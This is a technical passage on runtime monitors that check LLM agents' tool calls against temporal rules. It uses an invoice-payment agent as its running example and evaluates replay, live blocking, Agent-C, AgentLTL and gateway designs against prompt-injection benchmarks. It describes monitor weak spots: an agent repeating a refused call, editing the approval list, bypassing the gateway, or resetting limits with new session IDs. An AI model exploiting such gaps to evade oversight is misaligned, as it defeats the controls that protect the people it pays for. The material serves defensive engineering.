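STAC's users write several messages per run, but a strict search of those messages found permission in 39 of the 483 runs, and it came before the harmful step in only 3 of them. Judging by tool names, 6 of the runs contained an approval.

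Kekatos and colleagues examined 1,980 runs from τ-bench to find out whether approvals are just hard to record. The customer-service agents in τ-bench must get the customer's confirmation before they change a booking or an order. Customers wrote about seven messages per run, and in 1,039 runs (52.5%) the customer gave explicit permission before such a change. So recorded runs can contain approvals if somebody is there to give them.

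τ-bench includes no attacks, so it can't supply a detection rate. It also has no approval tool, which means that a mapping based on tool names would miss every one of these permissions. The mapping would have to read the messages and decide whether "fine, but only the second flight" permits a given change. An agent with a request_approval tool is much easier to check.

The benign firing rate of 29.3% is weak evidence of how often the invoice company's rule would fire on harmless payments, because most of the invoice agent's harmless payments should follow a recorded approval. The company has to measure the rate on its own runs.

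### A rule about known payees

Kekatos and colleagues then tried a rule that AgentDojo's recordings could support. In place of an approval, it requires that the payee already appear in the account's records:

*G ∀p (transfer(p) → O known_payee(p)).*

In two banking runs, an agent makes the same three calls: it reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the legitimate run, the lookup returns the account number of a supplier whom the user has paid before, and the money goes to that account. In the attacked run, the money goes to an account number that no lookup returned. The call to send money has the same form in both runs, so a monitor needs the earlier calls and their results to distinguish them.

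The following figures compare the payee rule with the generic rule about moving money. They are lower than the banking figures in the earlier table because that table counts alarms from all five rules.

| Rule on GPT-4o's banking runs | Successful attacks flagged | Benign runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| no transfer without an approval | 79.2% | 44.0% (11 of 25) |
| no transfer to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 24.0% (6 of 25) |

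The payee rule nearly halved the false alarms and lost about nine percentage points of detection, but this apparent net benefit rests on five benign runs. The reduction was more modest in a larger sample of 700 benign banking runs from many models, where the payee rule removed 75 false alarms, or about 11 percentage points, and the median reduction per model was 8 points. The paper reports a tiny p-value for the improvement, but only the size of the reduction is informative, because the payee rule fires only where the generic rule also fires and so could never have added an alarm.

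A similar rule for email allowed only recipients from the user's own contacts. On workspace tasks, it reduced the false-alarm rate from 15.2% to 10.9%, but detection also fell, from 42.5% to 39.2%. When all five rules ran together, replacing two of the generic rules with these versions lowered the false-alarm rate over all tasks only from 29.0% to 24.2%, because harmless runs also set off the other three.

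The payee rule can't replace the payment rule. If Bolt is a regular supplier, run 2 satisfies the payee rule. The first payment to any new supplier breaks it, even if a person has approved the invoice. The rule suits an agent that has no approval step, or an agent could use it to decide when to ask for approval.

### Errors in the event mapping

A keyword-based mapping makes mistakes that are easy to overlook. The first version of Kekatos and colleagues' mapping treated "ack" as a sign of an approval, because it is short for "acknowledge". But "ack" is also part of "Slack", so the tools invite_user_to_slack and remove_user_from_slack counted as approvals, and each of their 595 calls silenced every rule for the rest of its run. The keyword "transaction" caused the opposite error. It matched get_most_recent_transactions, so the monitor treated reading a list of payments as making a payment.

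Kekatos and colleagues corrected both errors after their first results, without changing the formulas, and report the correction. Detection on AgentDojo rose from 61.6% to 70.1%, and firing on benign runs fell from 31.7% to 29.3%. On the Slack tasks, correcting the approval keywords raised detection from 40.3% to 63.9%.

The mapping still makes some errors. It agreed completely with human labels on 47 of 54 tool names (87%). Of the risk classes it assigned, 90% were correct, and it found 84% of the classes in the human labels.

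Repeating the replay with the hand-made labels raised detection on AgentDojo to 79.9%, but it also raised benign firing from 29.3% to 43.9%. Correcting the mapping can't fix a rule that fires on ordinary work. The corrected mapping recognised more of the risky actions in harmless runs, and the rules still found no approvals, so they fired more often.

A company with a few dozen tools shouldn't guess what they do from their names. Someone can go through the list of tools in an afternoon and mark which ones move money, delete things or return an approval. The monitor should report any tool that isn't on the list, so that a new or renamed tool doesn't go unchecked without anyone noticing.

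### A record with twelve fields

The recordings in all three attack collections also lacked real timestamps, so no rule about the age of an approval could run on them. Kekatos and colleagues had to write their own logs to test rules with time limits. On one of these logs, MonPoly allowed a data export 12 hours after the user's consent and flagged the same export after 48 hours. This confirms that the monitor handles time correctly, but it doesn't show how often agents act on expired consent.

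They propose twelve fields for every recorded event. They give only the fields' names, so the middle column below is an interpretation. The example is the second payment in run 3.

| Field | Likely meaning | Second payment in run 3 |
|---|---|---|
| timestamp | when it happened | 3 March, 14:07 |
| actor | who acted | invoice agent |
| tool | which tool was called | send_money |
| action | type of event | payment |
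| object | what the action concerns | Acme's invoice |
| recipient | who receives something | Acme |
| source | where the data came from | supplier lookup |
| approval_id | which approval covers it | 57, already used at step 3 |
| session_id | which run it belongs to | run 3 |
| state_before | state before the action | balance 9,600 |
| state_after | state after the action | balance 9,200 |
| trust_domain | how far to trust the source | company's own system |

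The approval number makes the fault in run 3 easy to see. However, the payment rule needs the amount, and the list has no field for it, so the company would have to add one or include the amount in the object.

The program that runs the agent has nearly all of this information when it makes a tool call, so recording it takes little extra work. The state fields may be an exception if they require an extra query to the bank. Adding a field for approvals doesn't help, though, if nobody in the agent's setting can approve anything. If AgentDojo added an approval_id to every event, for example, the field would always be empty.

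### Which history to trust

A history-dependent rule fails if someone can falsify the history it relies on. To prevent this, Kekatos and colleagues tested trusting a value only if it came back from a lookup that the agent itself had issued. A payee is then "known" only if the agent queried the account's records and the answer contained the payee. The same text elsewhere in the trajectory doesn't count.

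In the replay, the stricter payee rule flagged the same 403 of 576 successful banking attacks and the same 6 of 25 benign runs as before. It removed the weakness for all the manipulations tested, but it can't help if the system that answers the lookup is unreliable.

For the invoice agent, an approval should count only if it is the result of a request_approval call in the same run. The monitor should ignore any other text that reports an approval. A company can't tell from ordinary recordings whether its rule has this protection, because rules with and without it give the same verdicts on them. The company also has to check the rule on test runs in which other text reports an approval but no request_approval call returned one.

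### How many alarms are true

The example with o1's rules in the previous section showed that most alarms can be false when harmful runs are rare. To work this out for any rule, write h for the share of runs that are harmful, d for the detection rate and b for the benign firing rate. By Bayes' theorem, the share of alarms that are true is

*h·d / (h·d + (1 − h)·b).*

Suppose again that 1 run in 1,000 is harmful. For the five generic rules, the share is then

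*0.001 × 0.701 / (0.001 × 0.701 + 0.999 × 0.293) ≈ 0.0024,*

or about 0.24%. In 100,000 runs, 100 are harmful and the rules flag 70 of them. They also flag about 29,300 of the 99,900 harmless runs. Someone who investigates the alarms in random order will look at more than 400 on average for each harmful run.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about programs that detect intrusions into computer networks. He imagined a site with a million log records a day, of which 20 belonged to intrusions. If a detector caught 70% of those 20 records and flagged only 1 in 100,000 harmless records, about 58% of its alarms would be true. He concluded that the false alarm rate limits such a system far more than the detection rate does, and he expected staff to ignore the alarms if most were false.

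For the agent rules too, the share of alarms that are true depends more on the benign firing rate than on detection. With perfect detection and the same benign firing rate, the share would rise only from 0.24% to 0.34%. If benign firing fell to 0.1%, with detection still at 70.1%, it would be 41%. The payee rule, with 70.0% detection and 24.0% benign firing, gives 0.29%. VIGIL did much better on its own test runs, with 96% detection and 10% benign firing, but even those rates give only about 1%.

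Replay can be more useful than these calculations suggest. A rule tends to flag the same harmless action each time it occurs, so the 29,300 false alarms probably have a small number of causes. If several hundred of them come from one harmless monthly transfer, a person can recognise the pattern after a few cases and correct the rule or the mapping. The company can then replay the same runs and count again. It should also check that the corrected rule still catches run 2, because a change that removes false alarms can also make the rule miss real violations.

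An unflagged run can still be harmful. At the rates above, about 4 in 10,000 unflagged runs would be harmful, compared with 10 in 10,000 of all runs.

### Three hundred runs without a violation

Suppose the company tests its agent on 300 invoices before release and replay finds no violation. The agent may still break the rule sometimes. If its true violation rate is ε, the probability of N clean runs in a row is (1 − ε)ᴺ, provided the runs are independent. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) sets this probability equal to a small number δ to find the highest rate that the clean runs can't rule out:

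*(1 − ε)ᴺ = δ.*

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05, and with N = 300 the solution is ε ≈ 0.0099. The company can so say with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below about 1%. For larger samples, dividing 3 by the number of runs gives approximately the same bound, which here is 3/300, or 1%. With only ten clean runs, the 95% upper bound would be 26%.

An agent that handles 1,000 invoices a month could make nearly ten unapproved payments a month and still be within a 1% bound. To lower the bound to 1 in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 clean runs. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows that a moderate number of tests reveals little about rare faults. For example, 520 clean tests are 77% as likely if a harm occurs in 0.1% of cases as if it occurs in 0.05%, so they do little to show which rate is correct.

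The bound also holds only for the conditions that the company tested. Kaur's requirements include independent trials and test inputs that represent real use. Thirty repetitions of the same ten invoices aren't 300 independent tests, because a fault that appears only with foreign invoices would never show up if all ten were domestic. Runs without any payment shouldn't count towards the 300, and the count starts again with a new model or prompt.

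The bound is weaker still if the monitor can miss violations. If the company's monitor caught only 70% of violating runs, 300 runs without an alarm would limit the true rate to about 1.4% rather than 1%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, similarly advises readers of drug trials to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for serious adverse effects before relying on a statement that none were seen.

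Human review can also distort the count. Suppose an employee checked every payment during the test and stopped the bad ones, and the company counted only the payments that went through. The clean record then shows that the agent and the employee together rarely make mistakes. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* points out that the company needs the failure rate without the reviewer if it plans to let the agent work alone. The company can get closer to that rate by recording every payment the agent proposed and including the stopped ones in its count of violations.

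## Checking a call before it runs

Replay reports run 2 only after Bolt has been paid. A live check applies the same rule when the agent proposes the payment, so the program running the agent can still refuse it.

### From proposal to response

In run 2, the agent has read the inbox and obtained an approval for Acme when it proposes to pay Bolt. The live check works as follows:

1. The program running the agent holds the call back and passes it to the monitor.
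2. The event mapping turns the call into "payment to Bolt of 400".
3. The monitor appends this event to a copy of the run so far.
4. It evaluates each rule on the extended copy. The copy contains a payment to Bolt but no earlier approval for Bolt, and no later event can repair that, so the run would break the payment rule.
5. The program carries out the response that the company has chosen for this rule, which here is to block the call. The agent receives an explanation in place of a result.
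6. The monitor discards the extended copy. If the call had run, the monitor would have kept the event and added the tool's result.

Step 6 matters if each approval covers one payment. Suppose the monitor kept the refused payment in its history and the agent then got an approval for Bolt and tried again. The monitor would count two payments against one approval and refuse the second attempt too.

Some models propose several calls in one turn. If the agent in run 3 proposes both payments to Acme together, the monitor has to check the second against a run that already includes the first. If it checks both against the same history, which contains one unused approval, it will allow both.

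Blocking is only one of the possible responses.

| Response | What happens to the payment to Bolt | Where it suits |
|---|---|---|
| allow | it goes through | no rule is broken |
| warn | it goes through, and the monitor logs a warning | a new rule that is still on trial |
| block | it doesn't go through, and the agent can try something else | mistakes that the agent can correct |
| ask a person | it waits until someone decides | a missing approval |
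| substitute | another call runs in its place, such as request_approval for Bolt, 400 | cases with a known safe alternative |
| stop the run | it doesn't go through, and neither does any later call | repeated violations or signs of an attack |

In AgentLTL, each constraint has a severity level that determines the response. The wording of a refusal probably matters too. An agent that reads "no approval for Bolt, 400, in this run" can ask for approval, but one that reads only "error" may repeat the call.

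### A rule that no single call breaks

Suppose the company also wants the agent to enter every payment in its ledger eventually, using a tool called record_payment. After paying Acme, the agent reads the inbox again, then asks for approval of another invoice. The ledger entry is missing, but the agent can still make it, so the verdict stays undecided and the monitor has no reason to block either call.

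If the program treats the final answer as a proposal too, the monitor can check the ledger rule against the complete run when the agent tries to finish, and send the agent back to make the entry if it's missing. This doesn't help if the agent crashes or reaches its limit on tool calls first.

### What a monitor can enforce by stopping the agent

The difference between the payment rule and the ledger rule is an instance of a general result. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) considers monitors that watch a program's steps and terminate the program when it is about to violate a policy, and shows that they can enforce only safety properties. The argument has three premises, in which ok(σ) means that the monitor accepts run σ.

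**The monitor checks each run separately.** A set of runs complies with the policy if and only if ok(σ) holds for every run σ in the set. This condition excludes policies that compare runs, such as the rule that outside emails must not influence whom the agent pays.

**The monitor can't see the future.** If it rejects a finite run τ, it must also reject every continuation of τ:

*if ok(τ) is false, then ok(τσ) is false for every σ.*

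The program might stop right after τ, so the monitor can't allow an unacceptable τ on the chance that a later step will correct it. Once the monitor stops the program at τ, no continuation of τ can occur.

**The monitor must reject a bad run after finitely many steps.** In symbols,

*if ok(σ) is false, then ok(σᵢ) is false for some i,*

where σᵢ again stands for the first i steps of σ.

If the policy forbids a run σ, then by the third premise the monitor rejects some finite beginning σᵢ of that run, and by the second premise it rejects every continuation of σᵢ. So σᵢ is a bad prefix. Every forbidden run therefore has a bad prefix, which makes the policy a safety property.

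The ledger rule does not meet the second premise. A run that ends just after a payment breaks the rule, but adding a ledger entry to the same run satisfies it. A monitor that can only stop the agent must either allow the payment and risk a missing entry, or refuse every payment. Refusing every payment does enforce the rule, because an agent that never pays has nothing to record. As Schneider notes, a monitor can always enforce a policy by enforcing a stricter one, but the stricter policy may also forbid harmless runs, or in the extreme case all runs.

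A less drastic replacement is "after a payment, the agent may make no other call until it has entered that payment in the ledger". This is a safety rule, and a monitor can enforce it by blocking everything except the entry, but the rule still doesn't guarantee that the agent will make the entry. In a similar example from Schneider, a seller whose customer has paid may do nothing except provide the service, but can comply by doing nothing.

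Monitors can't enforce every safety property. A 24-hour deadline for paying approved invoices is a safety property, but the deadline can still pass after a monitor stops the agent. Schneider points out that a monitor can enforce a limit counted in the program's own steps. If the rule allowed at most ten tool calls between an approval and its payment, the monitor could stop the agent before the eleventh. The monitor must also detect every relevant step, and the program must not be able to alter the monitor's memory. For example, an agent with command-line access to the machine that stores the list of approvals could add Bolt to the list.

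Monitors for agents usually refuse a call and let the agent continue instead of terminating it. Schneider also considered this option and found that adding it doesn't enlarge the set of enforceable policies. It matters a lot in practice, though, because a language model can read the refusal and propose something better.

### Holding a call and adding one

Whether a monitor can enforce only safety properties depends on what it can do. In *Edit Automata* (2003), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker described monitors that can also suppress an action without ending the program, or insert an action of their own. That model covered only programs that eventually stop. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), they extended it to programs that may run forever and proved that such monitors can enforce some policies that aren't safety properties.

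They require a monitor to be sound and transparent. It is sound if the actions it lets out always obey the policy, and transparent if it preserves the effect of a program whose behaviour was already acceptable. Refusing every payment is a sound way to enforce the ledger rule but not a transparent one.

An editing monitor can ensure that no payment is left without a ledger entry by holding the payment back. When the agent proposes to pay Acme, the monitor stores the call. When the agent proposes the matching ledger entry, the monitor releases the payment and then the entry. If the agent never proposes the entry, the monitor never releases the payment.

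This works for what Ligatti and colleagues call infinite renewal properties. An endless run satisfies such a property if and only if it keeps returning to a point where everything so far is acceptable. The class includes all safety properties and some liveness properties. It includes the ledger rule only if payments don't overlap endlessly. If the agent always started a new payment before recording the last one, each payment would eventually get its entry, but they would never all have one at the same time, so the monitor would never release anything. In practice an agent's run ends, and the monitor could release the stored calls then.

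The harder problem is that an agent chooses its next call after reading what the last one returned, whereas the model of Ligatti and colleagues treats the program's intended actions as a given sequence. If the ledger entry requires the bank's transaction number, the agent can't propose the entry until the payment has gone through, and the monitor won't release the payment until the agent proposes the entry. Insertion avoids this deadlock because ordinary code can make the ledger entry after each successful payment, so the company no longer has to rely on the agent for it.

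Holding a call for a person's approval combines suppression with insertion. In run 2, the monitor holds the payment to Bolt and shows someone the payee, the amount and that approval is missing. If the person agrees, the monitor records an approval for Bolt and then releases the payment, so the finished run satisfies the rule. If the person refuses, the monitor drops the payment and sends the agent the reason.

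The payment rule is a safety property, so the monitor could have enforced it without this step, but the step allows a payment that lacked only an approval to go through. A person may also know of an approval that the trajectory doesn't record, such as one given by telephone. The monitor should check the call again before releasing it, because another run may have paid the invoice while the approval was pending.

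### Scoring and blocking with one specification

AgentLTL can use its constraints to check runs offline and live, and to train a model. Its formulas combine temporal operators, variables and ready-made tests. *Before(a, b)* is true if the first call to a comes before the first call to b, *CalledN* compares the number of calls to a tool with a limit, and *CalledWithResult* looks for a call with given arguments and a given result.

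None of these tests directly expresses the company's payment rule. *Before(request_approval, send_money)* compares only the first call to each tool, so runs 2 and 3 both pass. A stricter version might require, for every payment in the run, a call to request_approval with the same payee and amount and the result "approved". This catches run 2 in a finished recording. But *CalledWithResult* searches the whole run, so an approval after the payment also counts. In a live check, the payment to Bolt wouldn't be a definite violation, since someone might still approve it, and the monitor would allow it. The company would have to write its own test, to which AgentLTL passes the run and the position to examine. One specification can serve for both recordings and live checks only if its author has considered what each formula means on an unfinished run.

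Elkoussy and Perez measured the effect of blocking by giving seven open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) tasks that prescribe a procedure. The tasks covered twelve kinds of procedure at five levels of difficulty, and each model completed 360 runs in each of three settings. The eight tools had names such as tool_a and did integer arithmetic. A typical task was to fetch a list of numbers, send the even ones to one tool and the odd ones to another, and add up the results. A program generated the constraints from the correct sequence of calls, which had between 2 and 50 steps.

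In the baseline setting, the agent ran without interference. Under "block-and-warn", the monitor refused a violating call and returned a warning, but if the agent immediately repeated the identical call, the monitor allowed it. Under "soft-block", the monitor refused repeated calls too, and it ended the run after three violations of the same constraint. The compliance score is the weighted share of satisfied constraints.

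| Model | Compliance: baseline | Block-and-warn | Soft-block | Correct answers: baseline | Block-and-warn | Soft-block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 | 32.5% | 30.0% | 27.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 | 50.8% | 91.1% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 | 43.3% | 40.3% | 41.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 | 55.6% | 78.6% | 32.5% |
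| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 | 98.9% | 84.2% | 91.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 | 94.4% | 71.1% | 64.4% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 | 82.8% | 76.7% | 59.7% |

Block-and-warn raised compliance for five of the seven models, by 0.06 to 0.27. It lowered compliance for the two models with the highest baselines, Qwen3.5-397B by 0.013 and Qwen3-Next-80B by 0.045. Soft-block gave the lowest compliance of the three settings for Qwen3-Next-80B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.6. The number of such models is four in the paper's text but three in its figures. Soft-block was the best setting for Qwen3.5-397B.

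The effect on accuracy was less favourable. Elkoussy and Perez report that block-and-warn raised accuracy by 1.9 percentage points on average, but only because of large gains by Gemma-4-31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The other five models gave fewer correct answers than before, and all seven did under soft-block. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had answered correctly 94% of the time while often ignoring the prescribed order, and making it follow the order more closely lowered its accuracy by 23 points.

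These scores don't transfer directly to a rule such as "no unapproved payment". Many of the constraints require the agent to make certain calls, so a run that the monitor ends early loses points for everything the agent had left to do. Stopping run 2 at the payment to Bolt, however, would still comply with the payment rule. Warnings could also raise the scores, because the constraints came from the correct solution and could hint at how to solve the task. A refusal under the payment rule gives the agent much less help.

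The exception for repeated calls would be a serious mistake in a payment rule, because an agent could pay Bolt by repeating the refused call. In the experiment, models repeated the refused call after only about 2% of some 135,000 interventions, although one model, Gemma-4-26B, accounted for roughly 70% of the interventions. An agent that makes thousands of payments will eventually repeat a refused one, and the company should block the repeat too.

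Elkoussy and Perez also used the compliance score as half of the reward for training a small model, Qwen3-4B. The other half depended on the answer and on how closely the run matched the correct sequence. After training on 300 simplified tasks, the model's accuracy on the full set rose from 13.4% to 57.2% and its compliance from 0.562 to 0.775. On simplified versions of two procedures it hadn't trained on, accuracy rose from 7.7% to 46.2%. The model still couldn't do some tasks with nested loops, and the result comes from one model. Training also reinforces any gap in a rule. For example, a model trained on the original payment rule would get full marks for run 3.

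### Regenerating a call until it complies

A refusal normally costs the agent a turn. Agent-C, the system that Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, describe, intervenes earlier, while the model is still writing the call. The payment rule in its language could be:

```
before(
  send_money(payee=p, amount=a), True,
  r:request_approval(payee=p2, amount=a2),
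  p2 == p && a2 == a && contains(output(r), "approved")
)
```

The second call must have happened before the first, with the same payee and amount, and its output must contain "approved". A rule can also look up the current state of a tool. In one of Kamath and colleagues' examples, the monitor looks up an order's owner in the shop's database before the agent may see the order. The company could count the unused approvals for a payment of 400 to Acme in the same way, which would also stop the second payment in run 3.

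With an open-weight model, Agent-C produces a call as follows:

1. The model writes the name of a tool, then its arguments one at a time. If an argument has the wrong type, such as text where the tool needs a number, Agent-C deletes that argument and has the model write it again.
2. When the call is complete, Agent-C appends it to the run so far and asks a constraint solver whether any continuation could still satisfy all the rules.
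3. If the answer is yes, the call runs. Otherwise Agent-C deletes the call back to the tool's name and has the model try again.
4. If the model reaches a limit on attempts, Agent-C gives it an error message instead of running a call.

In run 2, Agent-C would delete the payment to Bolt before it became a proposal, and the model might write a request for Bolt's approval next. This method needs the probabilities of all possible next tokens, which companies that sell access to closed models don't reveal. For those models, Agent-C checks each complete call and prompts the model again if the call fails the check.

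Kamath and colleagues prove that if a run complies with the rules, it still complies after adding any call that Agent-C returns. An unfinished run complies if some continuation could still satisfy the rules. Agent-C therefore checks the ledger rule in full only when the model tries to finish. If an entry is missing at that point, Agent-C ends the run with an error status, so the guarantee covers only runs that end normally.

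The proof also assumes that no other process changes the state of the tools. Suppose two agents each look up the approvals for Acme, find the same unused one, and pay. Both checks were correct at the time, but the agents have paid twice. To prevent this, the company needs to reserve an approval in the same step that checks it, as a booking database does when two customers want the last seat.

The tests used customer-service tasks from τ-bench, 115 in retail and 50 for an airline, plus 17 tasks in each setting in which the user tries to get something that the policy forbids. These are the results for the ordinary retail tasks:

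| Model | Runs within policy: without Agent-C | With Agent-C | Tasks completed within policy: without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 37.7% | 100% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% | 100% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5 | 91.9% | 100% | 71.0% | 73.6% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful action on 29% of the forbidden retail requests without Agent-C, and on none with it. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably break the policy less often without Agent-C.

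The proof predicts the 100% result, so the result mainly confirms that the software works as designed. It doesn't show that the formal rules match the written policy. For actions that need the customer's consent, Kamath and colleagues gave the agent a tool called action_confirmed, which records the approval in the run. If the agent calls this tool when the customer hasn't agreed, the run still complies with the formal rules. An approval in the invoice example is stronger evidence, because the tool's result is a person's decision.

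The increase in completed tasks suggests that strict rules needn't make an agent less useful. Part of the increase may come from the measure, though, which counts only tasks completed within the policy. In one comparison, using Qwen3-32B on the airline tasks, the agent completed slightly more tasks within policy under AgentSpec's rules (38.7%) than under Agent-C (35.8%).

### Delay

With Qwen3-32B, an ordinary task took 480 seconds on average under Agent-C and 333 seconds without restrictions, an increase of 44%. The forbidden requests took 50 seconds under Agent-C and 28 seconds without restrictions. These times cover whole tasks, including any text the model had to rewrite and any extra turns that followed.

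Evaluating a rule is usually much faster than that. AgentSpec's predicates and VIGIL's solver took well under a second, which is little compared with the time a model needs to write a call. A solver can occasionally fail to finish on a hard formula, and Kamath and colleagues set a limit of two minutes. Their algorithm runs a call only if the solver has confirmed that it complies, so a payment without a verdict doesn't go through. This is a sensible default for payments, but for a tool that only reads the inbox, the company may prefer to let the call run and check it afterwards.

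Most of the extra work and delay comes after a call is refused. Agent-C compared its two methods on the retail tasks with the small model Qwen3-8B. Deleting and rewriting part of a call used 359 output tokens per turn, while prompting the model again from the beginning used 600. Under block-and-warn in AgentLTL, DeepSeek-V4-Flash made about 6 more tool calls per run than in the baseline, and Gemma-4-26B made about 10 more. If a person has to be asked, the delay depends on when that person looks at the request.

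### Work left half done

Refusing a call can do damage if the agent is partway through a task. Suppose the invoice agent pays Acme, then proposes a payment to Bolt before recording the first payment in the ledger. If the monitor stops the run, it prevents the payment to Bolt but leaves the Acme payment unrecorded, so the next run may pay Acme's invoice again. Elkoussy and Perez warn that ending a multi-step transaction early can leave a system in an inconsistent state. They tested their own responses only with tools that have nothing to undo.

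Blocking the single call is safer here, because the agent can still make the entry. If the company wants to stop the run, it can first let through a short list of clean-up calls, such as record_payment for payments that have already succeeded. A program can also undo some actions. It can cancel a hotel reservation if the agent isn't allowed to book the flight that goes with it, but it may not be able to reverse a bank transfer.

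It helps to check as early as possible. If the agent is about to pay ten related invoices, the monitor can check all ten before the first payment, instead of finding a missing approval at the seventh. The agent would have to submit the invoices together, so the company would need a tool that accepts a list of payments.

False alarms also do more harm in a live check than in replay, where they waste a reviewer's time. A wrong refusal can delay an invoice or interrupt a transaction. The benign firing rate from old recordings gives only a rough idea of how often this will happen, because an agent may propose the same harmless call several times after a refusal. The company can start with the "warn" response on real work, correct the rule until most warnings are justified, and then switch to blocking. Before switching, it should also run the agent with blocking on and a simulated bank to see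 how the agent reacts to refusals.

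## Attaching a rule to a tool so that every agent inherits it

A live check covers only the agent whose program runs it. Suppose another team at the company builds a refund agent that returns money to customers with send_money, the same tool the invoice agent uses. If its developer has never seen the payment rule, the refund agent can pay anyone any amount.

### In the agent, in the tool or at a gateway

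The company can put the rule in each agent's program, in send_money itself, or at a gateway in front of many tools.

| | Agent's program | Tool | Gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who maintains the rule | the agent's developer | the tool's developer, sometimes an outside vendor | usually a security or platform team |
| Agents covered | that agent only | every agent that calls the tool | every agent whose calls pass through |
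| History available | the whole trajectory, including messages | calls to this tool and the records its server keeps | calls and results that pass through, but no reasoning and no local tools |
| Omission that leaves a gap | the developer of a new agent doesn't copy the rule | someone adds a second payment tool without the rule | someone connects an agent directly to the bank |

A rule written into an agent's program is the easiest kind to start with but the hardest to share. In its launch post for a shared rule format, Microsoft complains that teams embed their rules in prompts, application code and the hooks of particular agent frameworks, so an organisation must rewrite the same policy for every framework it uses. If the refund agent runs on a different framework, the company will have to keep two versions of the payment rule consistent.

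A rule inside send_money applies to both agents. The tool's server can also mark an approval as used in the same step that sends the money, so two agents acting at the same moment can't both use it. But if the bank supplies send_money, the company can't edit it and has to put the rule in its own tool, which then calls the bank's.

A longer history can also cause mistakes. Suppose a person approves the invoice agent's payment of 400 to Acme, and Acme then asks the refund agent to return an overcharge of 400. If send_money keeps one list of approvals for all agents, the refund agent can use that approval to send the refund. The company can prevent this by giving each approval a number that only one agent can use.

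The payment rule probably belongs in the tool if the company controls that tool. A gateway is better for rules that involve tools from several suppliers, such as "no email to outsiders after reading customer records". To prevent agents from bypassing the gateway and connecting to the bank directly, the company can store the bank's password only at the gateway. Rules about what the agent writes to people usually have to stay in the agent's program, because neither the tool nor the gateway receives those messages.

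### The AgentCore gateway

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a gateway of this kind. Its *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced the service on 3 March. Security or compliance teams write rules outside the agents' code and store them in a policy engine. The gateway checks every request against those rules before letting it reach a tool.

The section on languages described Cedar, the gateway's original rule language, which denies by default and has no memory. AgentCore now also accepts Dogwood, which keeps the default denial and, as InfoQ (2026) explains, adds a second type of clause that can read the agent's earlier events. The payment rule, adapted from an example about selling shares in AWS's *Temporal policies*, could read:

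```
permit (principal, action == AgentCore::Action::"send_money", resource)
when temporal {
  formerly within 24h
  AgentCore::Action::"request_approval"::response{
    eventResource: resource,
    output.payee: context.input.payee,
    output.amount: context.input.amount,
    output.decision: "approved"
  }
};
```

"Formerly within 24h" means the same as O≤24h in temporal logic. The gateway permits the payment in run 1, refuses the payment to Bolt in run 2, and permits both payments in run 3. The company also needs an ordinary permit for request_approval, because without it the gateway refuses every request for approval and no payment can go through.

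For run 3, AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* has a pattern called "one-time-use approval", which permits a transfer only if no other transfer has completed since the last approval. This is the fresh-approval formula from the section on what a rule can forbid, and it has the same problem with two identical invoices. Dogwood can count events, but AWS's examples only compare a count with a fixed number, not with another count.

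The pattern may also fail if the agent sends both payments at once. AWS records a tool's result shortly after the call completes, so the gateway could check the second payment before it has a record of the first.

The gateway's history covers one session, which is a group of requests with the same session ID. The agent's application chooses the ID. The company can't rely on MCP to supply it, because Model Context Protocol lists the proposals "Make MCP Stateless" and "Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles" as final. According to AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation*, the gateway also ties each session to the caller's verified identity. If the invoice agent and the refund agent log in separately, they have separate histories even if they use the same ID, and neither can use the other's approvals. On a gateway without authentication, callers with the same ID share one history.

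A new session starts with an empty history. The payment rule requires an earlier approval, so the gateway refuses every payment in an empty session. A rule such as "at most three payments" instead allows an agent three more payments in each new session. AWS warns that such a limit is not a security control against a caller who can choose the session ID. A company that wants a firm daily limit should have send_money keep the day's total.

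The payment rule's time window can't be longer than 24 hours, so an approval from Friday afternoon can't cover a payment on Monday. Adding or changing a temporal rule ends the open sessions, so an agent about to pay an approved invoice has to get approval again. The company should therefore update its rules when no agents are working. It can first run a new rule in a mode that logs the gateway's decisions without enforcing them.

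AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more* (2025) promised that the gateway would intercept every tool call "without slowing down" the agents. AWS's guide to temporal policies gives no figures for the delay, but the service reports evaluation times to customers, so they can measure it themselves. *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* lists "deterministic enforcement with strong guarantees" among the benefits, but the guarantees cover only calls that go through the gateway, and they depend on correct rules.

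### The Agent Control Specification

In June 2026, Microsoft announced a different design, the Agent Control Specification (ACS). It defines a manifest file that developers can copy between agents and frameworks. The manifest lists points in an agent's loop at which the host (the program that runs the agent) must request a verdict.

Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)* defines eight points in an agent's run: when the agent starts, when input arrives, before and after each model call, before and after each tool call, before the final output, and when the agent shuts down. Microsoft's *Build agents you can trust across any framework with open evals* (2026) mentions only five.

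The payment rule belongs at the point before a tool call. The main part of its manifest, adapted from Microsoft's example of an email agent, would be:

```
policies:
  approved_payments:
    type: rego
    bundle: ./policy
    query: data.payments.verdict
intervention_points:
  pre_tool_call:
    policy_target: "$.tool_call.args"
    tool_name_from: "$.tool_call.name"
    policy:
      id: approved_payments
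```

The condition about approvals is written in Rego, an established language for access rules, and is in the policy folder, in a separate file from the manifest. The manifest sets when the host applies the rule and which data the rule receives.

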